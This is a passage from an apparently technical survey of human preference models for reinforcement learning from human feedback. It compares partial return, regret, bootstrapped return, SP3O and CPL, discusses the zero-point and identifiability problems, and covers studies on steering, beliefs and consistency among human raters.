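The evidence that regret describes human preferences better than partial return comes from one small grid task, with rewards that people had just learned. This setup could favour either formula. Seeing rewards as dollar amounts may encourage people to add up what happens in a segment, whereas practising the whole task may encourage them to think about what comes next. Someone judging a real robot usually has no list of dollar values and no chance to practise the robot's task first.

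The regret model also assumes that people can recognise the best action, which was difficult in the grid. Its better predictions suggest that a rough idea of the best action may be enough. But state values generally rise as the van nears its destination, so a person who only checked whether it was getting closer would often give the same answers as someone judging regret. The losses above do not show which of the two people were doing.

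The van's moves also had fully predictable results, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that regret and change in expected return are the same in that case. The 2022 data therefore cannot show whether people would praise a bad decision that turned out well. In the Hatgis-Kessell experiments, which used a similar grid, displaying each segment's regret or partial return moved people's choices towards the displayed quantity, so the ranking of the formulas may depend partly on the interface.

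### Judging by what comes next

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) calls partial return and regret the two mainstream preference models. Two other proposals lie between them. Both add an estimate of what will follow the segment, but neither considers how good the starting position was or requires the judge to know the best policy.

Marklund and Van Roy call their score the bootstrapped return:

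$$B(\sigma) = R(\sigma) + V(s_{\text{end}})$$

Here $V$ has no asterisk because it stands for whatever the judge believes will follow, even if the belief is wrong. Suppose a robot should reach a treasure on the right-hand side of a grid as quickly as possible. One segment moves it one step to the left edge, and another moves it two steps towards the treasure. A judge who believes that the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right will choose the first. A learning program that uses the regret formula with a correct model of the grid, and assumes the judge knows that the grid doesn't wrap around, will infer that the left edge itself is rewarding. With the bootstrapped return, the program can attribute the choice to a mistaken belief about what comes next and still infer the right goal.

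To do this, the program has to fit both a reward function and a value function to the same choices. The two can be separated because the value function applies only to each segment's last state. If two segments end in the same state, the values cancel and the choice depends only on the rewards. Marklund and Van Roy prove that preferences between segments can be used to recover a reward function that ranks whole futures as the judge would, under two main conditions. Some reward function must be able to express the judge's preferences over futures, and the judge must imagine every segment continuing under one fixed policy in one fixed world. A judge who expects more of the agent as it improves would break the second condition.

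Allowing for mistaken beliefs takes a lot of data. In a simulation with a five-by-five grid, two artificial judges had the same goal but different beliefs about whether the grid wrapped around. The program recovered the same rewards from both, but when the two segments in a pair ended in different cells, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce its error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when both segments ended in the same cell.

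The other proposal assumes that the judge estimates how well the agent they are watching will do. In Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), who present it in *SP3O*, the score of a segment of $L$ steps is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{L-1} \gamma^{k-1} r(s_k,a_k) + \gamma^{L-1}\, \hat{Q}^{\pi}(s_L,a_L).$$

The last term is the judge's estimate of the action value of the final step under the agent's policy $\pi$. Assmus and colleagues argue that people may not know the best policy but can learn how this agent tends to behave by watching it. Assuming the best policy can lead to a different judgement from assuming the agent's own. An agent at the edge of a cliff two steps from its goal is in a good position if it never slips, but in a bad one if it often does.

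In this model, longer segments reduce the effect of the judge's errors, because the estimate comes later and has less weight. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the estimate keeps 96% of its weight after a five-step segment and 61% after a fifty-step one. But a person can compare fewer long segments in the same viewing time, which makes the results noisier. SP3O's algorithm trains the policy on the comparisons without fitting a reward function. In simulated robot tasks, it did better than three similar algorithms over the longest horizons, with at least one of the segment lengths tested. A program generated the preferences from the task's real rewards, including those that followed each segment, so these results do not show that people judge this way.

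Two walks in the corridor show how much the starting position matters. In one, the agent starts ten steps from the goal and takes two steps towards it. In the other, it starts three steps from the goal and takes two steps away. The table gives each walk's score without discounting, and people are more likely to choose a walk with a higher score. The SP3O scores use the agent from the first section that steps the wrong way one time in four.

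| Model | What the judge has to know | Two steps towards, from ten away | Two steps away, from three away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Only the rewards in the segment | -2 | -2 |
| Negated regret | The value of the best action and of the agent's action at each step | 0 | -4 |
| Bootstrapped return, with correct beliefs about the best policy | Nothing for certain, since any belief about what follows will do | -10 | -7 |
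| SP3O | Roughly how well this agent will do after the segment | -18 | -12 |

Regret ranks the agent that acted well from a poor position higher, while the bootstrapped return and SP3O rank the one that acted badly but is still closer to the goal higher. The weights fitted to the delivery data would give the first walk only a 57% chance of being preferred, because people in that study made some allowance for a poor start but less than regret requires. This disagreement disappears if both segments start in the same state. Regret and the bootstrapped return then give the same ranking, provided the task involves no chance and the judge's beliefs are correct.

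## What does an agent learn if the wrong model is assumed?

A program that learns from people's choices has to assume a formula for how they choose, and that formula may be wrong. If people judge by regret but the program assumes partial return, it learns a function close to the optimal advantage. An agent that treats this function as reward often still behaves well, but errors in the function can make the agent avoid the end of the task or rush towards it. Even if people judged perfectly by partial return, their choices might not be enough to identify the best policy.

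### What unlimited answers would reveal

Knox and colleagues (2022) asked what a program could learn from ideal data. Suppose a simulated judge follows a preference model exactly and compares every possible pair of segments of a given length infinitely often. The model is identifiable if every combination of reward function and discount factor that best fits the judge's answers has the same optimal policies as the judge's own. The rewards may differ, because many reward functions lead to the same decisions.

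The regret model is identifiable. A segment has zero regret if every action in it is optimal, and positive regret otherwise. The judge therefore ranks zero-regret segments above all others. A reward function that fits the judge's answers perfectly must reproduce this ranking. The actions in the top-ranked segments are exactly the optimal actions in each state, which determine the optimal policies. The proof allows for random errors, as long as the judge chooses the segment with lower regret more than half the time and splits ties evenly. It does not show that people can recognise optimal actions.

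### What partial return can hide

Knox and colleagues found three situations in which answers based on partial return leave the best policy unknown.

One example is a choice between a safe action that earns 0 and a risky one that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The risky action is better because it earns 0.5 on average. If the prize were 9, it would lose 0.5 on average and the safe action would be better. In both cases, a judge who compares partial returns without error prefers winning to safety and safety to losing, so an agent cannot learn from the judge's answers which action is better. A judge who compares regret would rate both outcomes of the risky action above the safe action when the prize is 11, and below it when the prize is 9.

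Random errors in the judge's choices would help here. Suppose those choices follow the usual logistic formula, with rewards divided by ten. The judge then prefers safety to losing 73% of the time, and prefers winning to safety 75% of the time if the prize is 11 but only 71% if it is 9. A program could compare these frequencies to learn whether the prize is larger than the loss. The outcome-based version of regret has the same weakness, since it also credits the agent for good luck.

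The problem can arise even without chance. Suppose an agent can leave a room in one step with a reward of −10, or in two steps with a reward of −4 each. The two-step route is better, because its total is −8. If each of its steps had a reward of −6, it would be worse, with a total of −12. A judge who compares the rewards of single steps without error gives the same answers in both cases, because −4 and −6 are both higher than −10, so the answers don't show which route is better. Comparing two-step segments would solve this example, but Knox and colleagues show how to construct a similar one for any fixed segment length.

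The second situation arises when episodes can have different lengths, and random errors do not help with it. If every reward in the corridor rises from -1 to +1, the partial return of every two-step walk rises by 4. The differences between walks stay the same, and so do the judge's answers. But the agent now earns a point for every step it stays out of the goal, so it learns to avoid the goal instead of reaching it. A judge who compares walks by regret avoids this problem, because the same change makes entering the goal a mistake and the judge's answers change accordingly.

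In the third situation, each segment is a single step, so partial return is just the immediate reward and doesn't depend on the discount factor $\gamma$. In Shah and colleagues' example from the first section, one direction earns 4 and then 10, and the other earns 10 and then 0. An agent can learn from single-step comparisons how these rewards differ, but not whether $\gamma$ is above or below 0.6, which determines the better direction. Regret depends on $\gamma$ even for a single step, because it includes the value of what follows.

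With limited data, the practical difference between the two models can be small. Knox and colleagues created 100 random delivery grids and had each model learn from preferences it had generated. With 30 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour in 83 grids and the partial return model did so in 73. With 3,000 comparisons, the figures were 96 and 91.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

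In those simulations, each program assumed the right model. The more likely error in practice is to fit partial return to people who judge by something closer to regret. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, worked out what the program then learns. Both models are versions of one formula, in which $g$ is some function of a step:

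$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(\sum_{\sigma_1} g \,-\, \sum_{\sigma_2} g\right)}}$$

If people judge by partial return, $g$ is the reward $r$. If they judge by regret, $g$ is the optimal advantage $A^*$, because negated regret is the sum of the advantages. The fitting procedure produces the same numbers whether the programmer calls them rewards or advantages. The error occurs when a planner later sums advantages over a long horizon as if they were rewards.

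With the exact advantage, this does no harm. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all others are negative, so no agent can collect more than 0 in total. An agent that always takes the best action collects exactly 0. The value of every state under this "reward" is therefore 0, and the long-run value of an action is simply its advantage:

$$Q(s,a) = A^*(s,a) + \gamma \cdot 0 = A^*(s,a)$$

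A far-sighted agent and a myopic one then make the same choices, whatever the discount factor. In the corridor, a step towards the goal counts as 0 and a step away as -2. Each round trip back and forth therefore totals -2, so the agent has no loop with a positive total like those that trapped Knox and Stone's agents.

The exact advantage can be a better training signal than the true reward, because the agent learns immediately whether an action was right. Knox and colleagues trained Q-learning agents in 100 grids and found that the agents learned faster from an advantage function fitted to 100,000 simulated preferences than from the true reward, and faster still from the exact advantage.

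Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward of each step, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state, leaves the optimal policies unchanged. When moves have predictable results, choosing $\Phi = V^*$ turns the reward into the optimal advantage. Choosing half of $V^*$ gives a reward between the two, which also has the same optimal policies. A judge who gave state values only half the weight that regret requires would therefore do no harm, provided the weight was the same for the start and the end of a segment. In the delivery experiment, people gave the final state nearly twice as much weight as the starting state, so the result does not cover their answers.

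### Errors in the zero point

With limited data, a program learns only an approximation of the advantage, so its estimate for the best action in a state may be above or below 0. When all segments have the same number of steps, adding a constant to $g$ leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so the answers cannot be used to correct an error that is the same everywhere.

Suppose the agent in the corridor is eight steps from the goal, with a pit just behind it. Stepping into the pit ends the episode and is 10 worse than the best action. The table shows what an undiscounted agent collects if the learned advantage is correct apart from a constant.

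| Constant added to every step | Walking to the goal | One round trip back and forth | Stepping into the pit | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -2 | -16 | -6 | -12 | Steps into the pit |
| 0 | 0 | -2 | -10 | Walks to the goal |
| +2 | 16 | +2 | -8 | Paces forever |

An agent that takes the action with the highest learned value walks to the goal in all three cases, because the constant does not change the ranking of the actions.

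Programmers could remove the error by subtracting the highest learned value in each state, so that the best action always counts as 0. When Knox and colleagues did this in 90 small grids, maximising the sum and taking the highest immediate value gave the same results. However, they advise against it because it can distort the rewards if people actually judged by partial return. In the corridor, it would change the rewards for both directions from -1 to 0, and the rewards would no longer favour reaching the goal.

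Their preferred remedy is to include segments that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for each step spent waiting. For example, one segment might enter the goal and wait there for two steps, while another takes three steps towards the goal without reaching it. Neither contains a mistake, so a judge who follows regret chooses each half the time. If the program assigns $c$ to each correct step, the segments' sums are $c$ and $3c$, which match those choices only if $c = 0$. A judge who follows partial return would usually prefer the first segment, because its rewards sum to $-1$ instead of $-3$, and the program would correctly learn $c = -1$. The remedy therefore works without anyone having to decide which model is right.

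In 30 random grids, such segments moved the highest learned value in each state closer to 0, though not all the way. Agents that maximised the sum performed poorly without these segments and much better with them. The same weakness had appeared in the delivery game before the researchers added pairs that ended at different times.

### How often the error matters

Whether the remaining errors matter depends on loops, which are paths that return the agent to an earlier state. If the learned function has a positive sum around some loop, an undiscounted agent will never finish, which is harmful when the task should end. If every loop has a negative sum, the agent will eventually end the task, because its total reward would otherwise fall without limit. That is harmful when it should carry on indefinitely.

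Knox and colleagues tested this account in 1,080 runs, covering 90 grids, three amounts of data, two segment lengths, and judges with and without random errors. In 1,005 runs, maximising the sum and taking the highest immediate value earned the same return. In 73 of the other 75, the difference was in the direction expected from the loops, and in the remaining two both methods were close to optimal.

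The hypothesis came from an analysis of 90 small grids, apparently the same ones used to test it, so the test was not fully independent. The grids had at most ten cells, and the simulated judges followed regret exactly. The result is therefore better evidence for the explanation than for 7% as an estimate of how often the error matters elsewhere. Nobody has yet worked out what determines whether a learned function contains a positive loop, and Knox and colleagues warn designers against relying on luck.

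Many researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, give every episode the same length, which can hide the error. A constant error in the learned reward then adds the same amount to every episode, so it can't make the agent seek or avoid the end. Knox and colleagues suspect that researchers fix the length partly because partial return gives poor results in tasks of varying length. But a fixed length cancels only errors that are the same everywhere. If the learned reward is too high for all actions in one corner of a room, the agent still gains by staying there.

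The other practice is to take the action with the highest learned value and ignore what follows. Developers of language models do roughly this when they treat each answer as a separate task. This is the right way to use the learned function if people judge by regret, and the agent doesn't need to plan, but it makes the agent myopic if people judge by partial return. The table shows the consequences in the corridor.

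| How people judge | Agent maximises the sum over a long horizon | Agent takes the highest value now |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Reaches the goal if the zero point is right | Cannot tell the two directions apart |
| Regret | Reaches the goal if the zero point is close enough | Reaches the goal |

This may explain why partial return has worked well in practice even though it describes people's choices less well than regret does. Lin and Brown write without qualification that maximising the learned function still leads to an equivalent optimal policy. That is true of the exact advantage, but an approximation also needs a good enough zero point.

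### Learning a policy from regret directly

A designer who trusts the regret model can avoid learning a reward function altogether. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, developed a method, CPL, that fits a policy directly to people's choices. It relies on a variant of reinforcement learning in which the agent also earns a bonus for acting unpredictably. A number $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The best policy in this variant chooses better actions more often, and its probabilities reveal the advantages:

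$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

CPL puts the second expression into the regret model. The score of a segment becomes

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\, \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

and training adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ until these scores predict the choices as well as possible. Suppose $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, and the policy gives each of the two actions in one segment a probability of 80% and each of the two in another 20%. The predicted chance that a person prefers the first segment is $0.64/(0.64+0.04)$, or 94%. If people usually prefer the second, training shifts probability towards its actions.

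Adding a constant to every score in a state is impossible, because the probabilities would no longer add up to 1. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the optimal policy if it has unlimited preferences from a judge who follows their version of regret. That version differs from ordinary regret, but only slightly if $\alpha$ is small. In a state with four equally good actions, each has a probability of 25% and a score of $-1.39\alpha$, although none of them is a mistake.

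With limited data, many policies fit the choices equally well, and some favour actions that no segment contains. CPL therefore multiplies the score of the rejected segment by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Making the actions in both segments more likely by the same amount would otherwise leave the fit unchanged, but with this factor the preferred segment gains more than the rejected one, so training favours policies that stay close to the recorded behaviour.

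Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using 64-step segments from policies that succeeded about half the time. They mainly compared it with P-IQL, which fits a reward function under the partial-return assumption and then maximises it. With one comparison for every two segments, CPL did better than earlier methods on five of the six tasks when the agent received exact measurements, and about as well as P-IQL on most tasks when it received images. Training on images took 10.2 hours with CPL and 16.5 with P-IQL, and CPL used about a quarter as many parameters.

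A program labelled these segments by estimated regret, so the test shows how well CPL works when its assumption holds. P-IQL used an approximate advantage as its reward, and its respectable results fit the finding that mistaking advantage for reward is often tolerable.

Results with human preferences were mixed. On recordings of simulated walking and hopping robots, CPL scored higher than P-IQL in one hopping dataset (109 to 89) but lower in one walking dataset (48 to 72). Hejna and colleagues suggest that the walking preferences did not follow regret because a single person gave them by following rules planned in advance. This is plausible, but it also shows that CPL depends on how people judge. If people compared only partial returns in the corridor, CPL would learn to step in either direction with equal probability. CPL also requires knowing how strongly people discount later steps, which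 Hejna and colleagues acknowledge would be hard to communicate in practice.

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) adopts CPL for the same two reasons: reward-based preference models fit poorly, and the reinforcement learning stage is difficult. Lin and Brown have since used it to learn skills from a crowd of people who have different goals but share standards of safety. A second policy combines these skills to do a new task, so it can remain safe even if the new task's reward leaves safety out. Direct Preference Optimization, a widely used method for training language models, is the special case of CPL in which each segment is a single action and both segments start in the same state.

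### Using the agent's own prospects

SP3O also trains a policy without a reward function, but it assumes that people add the agent's likely future return to the rewards in the segment. In each round, the current policy produces several episodes, and the program cuts them into segments of $L$ steps and pairs these at random. Several judges compare each pair. If a share $p$ of them prefer the first segment, the program estimates the difference between the scores as

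$$D = \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is 1.1 if three quarters of them do. It then makes the actions in the better segment more likely, in proportion to $D$. Because it uses each set of answers for several updates, it corrects for how much the policy has changed since it produced the segments, and it limits this correction so that a few answers cannot change the policy too much.

Assmus and colleagues prove that the direction of the first update is on average the same as if the judges had compared whole episodes. This works because the judge's estimate for the last step stands in for everything that follows. If that estimate can be wrong by up to $\nu$, and the judges view $N$ steps in total, the error in the estimated value of the policy is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

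$$\nu\,\gamma^{L-1} + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{L}{N}\,\log\frac{2}{\delta}\right)^{1/2}.$$

As segments get longer, the first term shrinks and the second grows, which is the trade-off from the previous section. In a simulated running task, the best segment length did rise with the number of steps the judges could view.

The robot experiments used 50 simulated answers for every pair. With 1,000-step episodes and 20-step segments, a full run of 100 updates would require more than 11 million answers, far more than people could give. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits only tasks where feedback is easy to obtain.

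Another experiment used SP3O to make a language model's output less toxic, treating each sentence as a segment. SP3O did better than Online DPO and about as well as P3O, an earlier method; both of these compare whole outputs. With longer outputs, SP3O reached low toxicity sooner, while the other two became slower. But the judge was a program that scored each sentence separately, so this experiment did not test the assumption that judges consider what comes next.

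SP3O can tolerate some errors in its preference model. If judges also allow for a poor starting position, as regret requires, the updates still point in the right direction on average. The allowance depends only on where the segment starts, so it cancels out, as a constant bias does in COACH. But if judges ignore everything after the segment, the agent learns to look no further ahead than the segment's end.

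## Can people be led to judge in the way an algorithm assumes?

Each of these methods works best if people judge by the formula it assumes. A designer can look for a formula that describes people better, or can change how people judge until the assumed formula fits. Knox and Stone's trainers gave far-sighted agents more punishment without being told to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues deliberately tried to change how people turn what they want from an agent into a choice between two segments, without changing what they want. They displayed the quantity in the formula, trained people to work it out, and reworded the question.

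### Display, training and wording

All participants first learned the rewards of the delivery game and then compared short drives. In the first study, 39 people saw the partial return of each drive on the screen, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. Everyone answered the same question, "Which shows better behavior?", and nobody told them to use the numbers.

In the second study, with ten people per group, participants learned to calculate either the "score so far", which is the partial return, or the "biggest possible final score", which adds the best return still available. Both segments in a pair started in the same state, so ranking them by biggest possible final score is the same as ranking them by regret. Participants practised on 18 pairs, received corrections on 12 of them, and were told which rule not to use. The question then named the quantity, as in "which path has the highest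 score so far?", so this study tested the combined effect of training and wording.

The third study, with nine people per group, changed only the wording of the question. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?", the partial-return group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table shows the share of answers each formula predicted correctly, without allowing for random error. The first figure in each cell is for the control group and the second is for the group the researchers steered towards that formula. In the third row, people trained on the delivery game and then judged a different one.

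| Change | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

All four shifts towards partial return were statistically significant, but only the first two shifts towards regret were. Regret had less room to improve because it already predicted the control group's answers better than partial return did in every study. This was true even though the control groups in the last three studies had seen the score so far during practice, which could have favoured partial return.

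Training may have improved people's understanding of the game, since the judgements of people trained on regret also fitted partial return better than the control group's did. But a better understanding cannot explain why the judgements of people trained on partial return fitted regret worse than the control group's.

The small groups are another reason for caution. The significance tests treated every answer as a separate observation, although each person gave about 50, so the p-values probably make the results look more certain than they are. The researchers also replaced people who failed a comprehension check or preferred hitting a sheep. In the training study, they removed 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the partial-return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

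### The rewards learned from the changed answers

Showing people either partial return or regret helped a program learn rewards that led to near-optimal driving more often. The exception was partial return with the largest training sets, where the control group's answers worked equally well. Training people on regret also helped, but training them on partial return did not, even though their answers followed the formula much more closely.

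Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trace this failure to the zero-point problem. One segment ended early in only 72 of the 500 pairs, apparently too few to determine the zero point. The learned rewards improved when they added 50 artificial answers about pairs in which one segment reached the goal early. Teaching people to follow a formula therefore doesn't solve an identifiability problem in the formula itself.

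In the last two rows of the table, steering people towards regret left their answers about as close to the regret formula as before, yet the program still learned better rewards from them. Closer agreement with the formula can hardly explain the improvement. The researchers compared the reward results by looking at the curves, without a significance test, so the evidence for better rewards is weaker than the evidence for changed answers.

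### A new game and an element of chance

Showing people the true partial return or regret is impossible in most real tasks, because calculating either requires the rewards that the program is meant to learn. This is why Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call their first study a proof of concept. Training avoids the problem if people can practise on a task with known rewards and then apply the rule elsewhere. To test this, the researchers trained people on the delivery game and then had them judge a spaceship flying through asteroid fields, a task with different rewards.

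The partial-return rule carried over to a second game, but the regret rule did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since people had to learn a demanding calculation and then a new game. On a seven-point scale, the regret group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 in the partial-return group, and felt less able to work out the quantity they had been taught (4.6 against 6.0). But 2.4 is still close to "very easy", so the difficulty of the calculation seems a likelier cause than fatigue. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition, which the control groups already seemed to do.

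A further study added tunnels that moved the van to a random tunnel exit, so that regret and the change in expected return could differ. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to favour the change in expected return, but it significantly shifted answers towards regret. The question about decision-making had no significant effect. In the control group, the change in expected return predicted 67.8% of answers and regret predicted 65.9%, so it is unclear whether people normally judge the decision or its outcome.

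### What the judge thinks the agent can do

The regret formula also assumes that people compare each action with the best possible policy. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that people instead imagine how the agent will behave once training is over. If $\pi_b$ is the policy a judge imagines, a segment's score is

$$\sum_t \gamma^t A^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t).$$

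Suppose a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A judge who expects flawless driving will prefer the short road, but a car trained on that preference can go off the cliff if it sometimes swerves. If the judge expects poor driving, they will choose the inland road, which wastes time if the car drives well.

It might seem that a judge should always assume the best possible policy. Dandekar and colleagues argue that this is right only if the program receives unlimited answers without random errors and the agent can carry out any policy. Otherwise, the judge should hold whichever belief leads to the best trained agent that the available comparisons can produce. Nobody can calculate this belief in practice, but it provides a standard for measuring mistakes. If a judge's estimate of one action's value is wrong by $\delta$, the trained agent's expected return falls by at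 most

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 1 can therefore cause a loss of up to 10. The loss is smaller if the agent rarely visits the state where the error occurs. The proof covers comparisons of single steps, judges who make no random errors, and agents that store a separate decision for every state. It also assumes the ideal belief is accurate about how well the trained agent will do.

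The researchers tested less restricted cases by training agents with CPL in a seven-by-seven grid with a goal and two cliffs. Each agent made random moves at a fixed rate, and a simulated judge assumed either that rate or a wrong one. The table gives the average return.

| Rate the judge assumes | Agent: 0% random | Agent: 10% | Agent: 30% | Agent: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | -4.07 | -8.45 |
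| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | -4.92 | -10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | -0.88 | -3.70 | -8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | -0.32 | -4.14 | -7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. In the fourth, where the agent moved at random 10% of the time, assuming a flawless agent did better. Overestimating the agent was the safer error in this grid. Assuming a flawless agent lost only 0.4 when the agent moved at random 30% of the time and 1.1 when it did so half the time, while assuming random moves that never happened lost at least 4.4.

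### An experiment with a crashing car

Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether such beliefs affect real people. They recruited 259 participants and analysed 46 in each of three groups. One group first watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, the car drove faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. For example, it might overtake a slow car in one and stay behind it in the other. All the driving in these clips was legal and accident-free.

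People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the car drive well did (p = 0.015). The effect was small. For one person picked at random from each group, the chance that the one who saw the crash is more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the chance of the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

If people had judged only what happened in the clips, or had assumed perfect driving, the introductory video should have made no difference. However, the crash video may have made people more cautious about driving in general, whatever they thought of this car. Participants' written comments about the car's skills were more negative after the crash video, which supports the researchers' explanation, but a better control would show another car crashing. The analysis also kept only answers that people gave with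 extreme confidence, and the video might have affected which answers those were.

The researchers recommend telling judges about an agent's known limitations, or showing them its latest behaviour between rounds of training. They insist that the sample of behaviour be representative, because hiding failures would manipulate the judges. But even a representative sample shows what the agent can do now, while the ideal belief is about what it will do after training. An early sample could therefore make judges too pessimistic, which was the worse mistake in the grid.

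### Feedback as an answer to a question

If a change of wording can raise the share of answers that partial return predicts from 55% to 65%, no single formula describes how people judge in general. The finding that regret fits better applies to people answering a fairly neutral question about a particular task. But even people who read the question about immediate outcomes still gave weight to where the van ended up, so the wording does not determine everything.

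Knowing how their answers will be used can also change how people answer. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. According to WashU, the researchers' university, players who thought they were training an AI were more likely to insist on a fair share, even when it cost them money. They were apparently choosing what the AI should learn, which may differ from what they would otherwise have chosen.

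*Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) argues that training language models on human feedback is partly a form of survey research, because it collects, filters and combines people's judgements. It adds that raters do not answer freely, since they receive instructions in advance on how to interpret good behaviour. Whether such instruction is a fault depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes raters who apply the designers' judgement to new cases, raters who supply independent evidence, and raters who have some authority to decide as representatives of the public. Correcting raters until they agree with the designers suits those who apply the designers' judgement, but it undermines the independence that representatives of the public need.

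Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could reply that they teach people a way of expressing their goals without changing the goals. The reply is stronger for regret than for partial return. People trained on regret rated their agreement with the rule they had learned at an average of 6.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2 for people trained on partial return. The second group often gave answers that followed the rule rather than their own opinion. A program can still learn the rewards from such answers if it treats them as calculations rather than as statements of what people would choose.

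### When there may be no preference to measure

Training also assumes that people have a stable view to express. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some ratings of language models reflect no such view. People may answer out of politeness, form an opinion on the spot, or misunderstand the task. In one dataset, a person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another, a person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 for harmfulness and the same request in different words at 0.

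Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and attributed 57% of them to the person having no real preference. The 57% applies only to ratings already known to be inconsistent. Among all the closely similar pairs in this dataset that one person had rated twice, about 20% differed by that much.

The inconsistency can affect what a model learns. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts, because these raters had judged the prompts less harmful on average. The researchers see this as a bias towards permissiveness, but the scale may contribute, since someone who rates almost everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

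These ratings concern text, so they do not show how often people lack a preference between two drives or two robot movements. They do show a limit of training judges. Someone with no opinion can learn a rule for calculating a score and then answer with perfect consistency, but that consistency comes from the rule. To find out whether people already held a view, a designer would have to repeat some comparisons before training them, with and without changes in wording.

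### How long the training lasts

Participants in the delivery experiments gave their answers soon after the training, so nobody knows whether they would still follow the rule a week later. WashU reports that players in the ultimatum game kept insisting on fair shares after learning that they were no longer training an AI. But those players had adopted the habit themselves, while people trained on partial return had to follow a rule they only partly accepted, so they may stop following it sooner.

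A neutral question may work fairly well for a designer who assumes regret. Neither the question about decision-making nor training in another game brought people's answers significantly closer to regret, and the one new wording that did was meant for a different formula. A designer who assumes partial return has more to gain from training, but also needs pairs in which one segment ends early. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that a program could learn from both kinds of answer. Answers based on partial return would indicate that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and answers based on regret would indicate that buying the ticket was a mistake.

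## What if only the final state or the sequence of actions matters?

Partial return, regret and similar measures are all calculated from single steps, but people sometimes care only about the final result or about the order of actions. A chess coach, for example, may care only whether the game ends in a win. Feedback on single moves can still add up to the right total in that case, provided it measures how much each move changed the chance of winning. A host may care whether a visitor knocked before entering, and there may be no reward for single steps that expresses this kind of preference.

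### One score at the end

Knox and colleagues mention chess, go and soccer as games in which the reward stays constant until the end. If that constant is 0 and there is no discounting, the return is a single number, the score $g$ of the final state:

$$G = g(s_{\text{end}})$$

Let $g$ be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The value of a state is then the chance of success from there. Any clip that stops before the end has a partial return of 0, so when the usual preference formula compares two such clips, it gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, even if one shows a brilliant move and the other a blunder.

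A judge can comment on every move by saying how much it changed the chance of success:

$$h_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the chance starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.8, then 0.6, then 1. The three judgements are +0.3, -0.2 and +0.4. They add up to 0.5, which is the final score of 1 minus the starting chance of 0.5. Each chance in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The starting chance is the same for all routes from the same start, so the route with the highest total also has the highest final score. A route that returns to the state it started from adds up to 0, so no loop has a positive total.

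Here an agent should add up the signals without discounting them. A myopic agent would avoid the second move if another move earned more than -0.2, even though the second move led to a certain win. With a discount factor below 1, the terms cancel only if the judge compares $\gamma V(s_{t+1})$ with $V(s_t)$, which people are unlikely to do by instinct.

The judge only has to recognise success and rate each position the same way when a move leads into it as when the next move leads out of it. Their ratings of intermediate positions can be wrong. If the judge had rated the second position 0.7 instead of 0.8, the judgements would have been +0.2, -0.1 and +0.4, which still add up to 0.5. But if the judge rated it 0.8 on arrival and changed their mind to 0.7 before the next move, the total would be 0.6. People who revise their opinion of an agent while watching it may be inconsistent in this way.

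Judging decisions rather than results takes more knowledge, because the judge has to average over everything that could have followed a move. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, analyse this case. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected final score of policy $\pi$, and let the judge score each action by its advantage over some fixed policy $\mu$. Then

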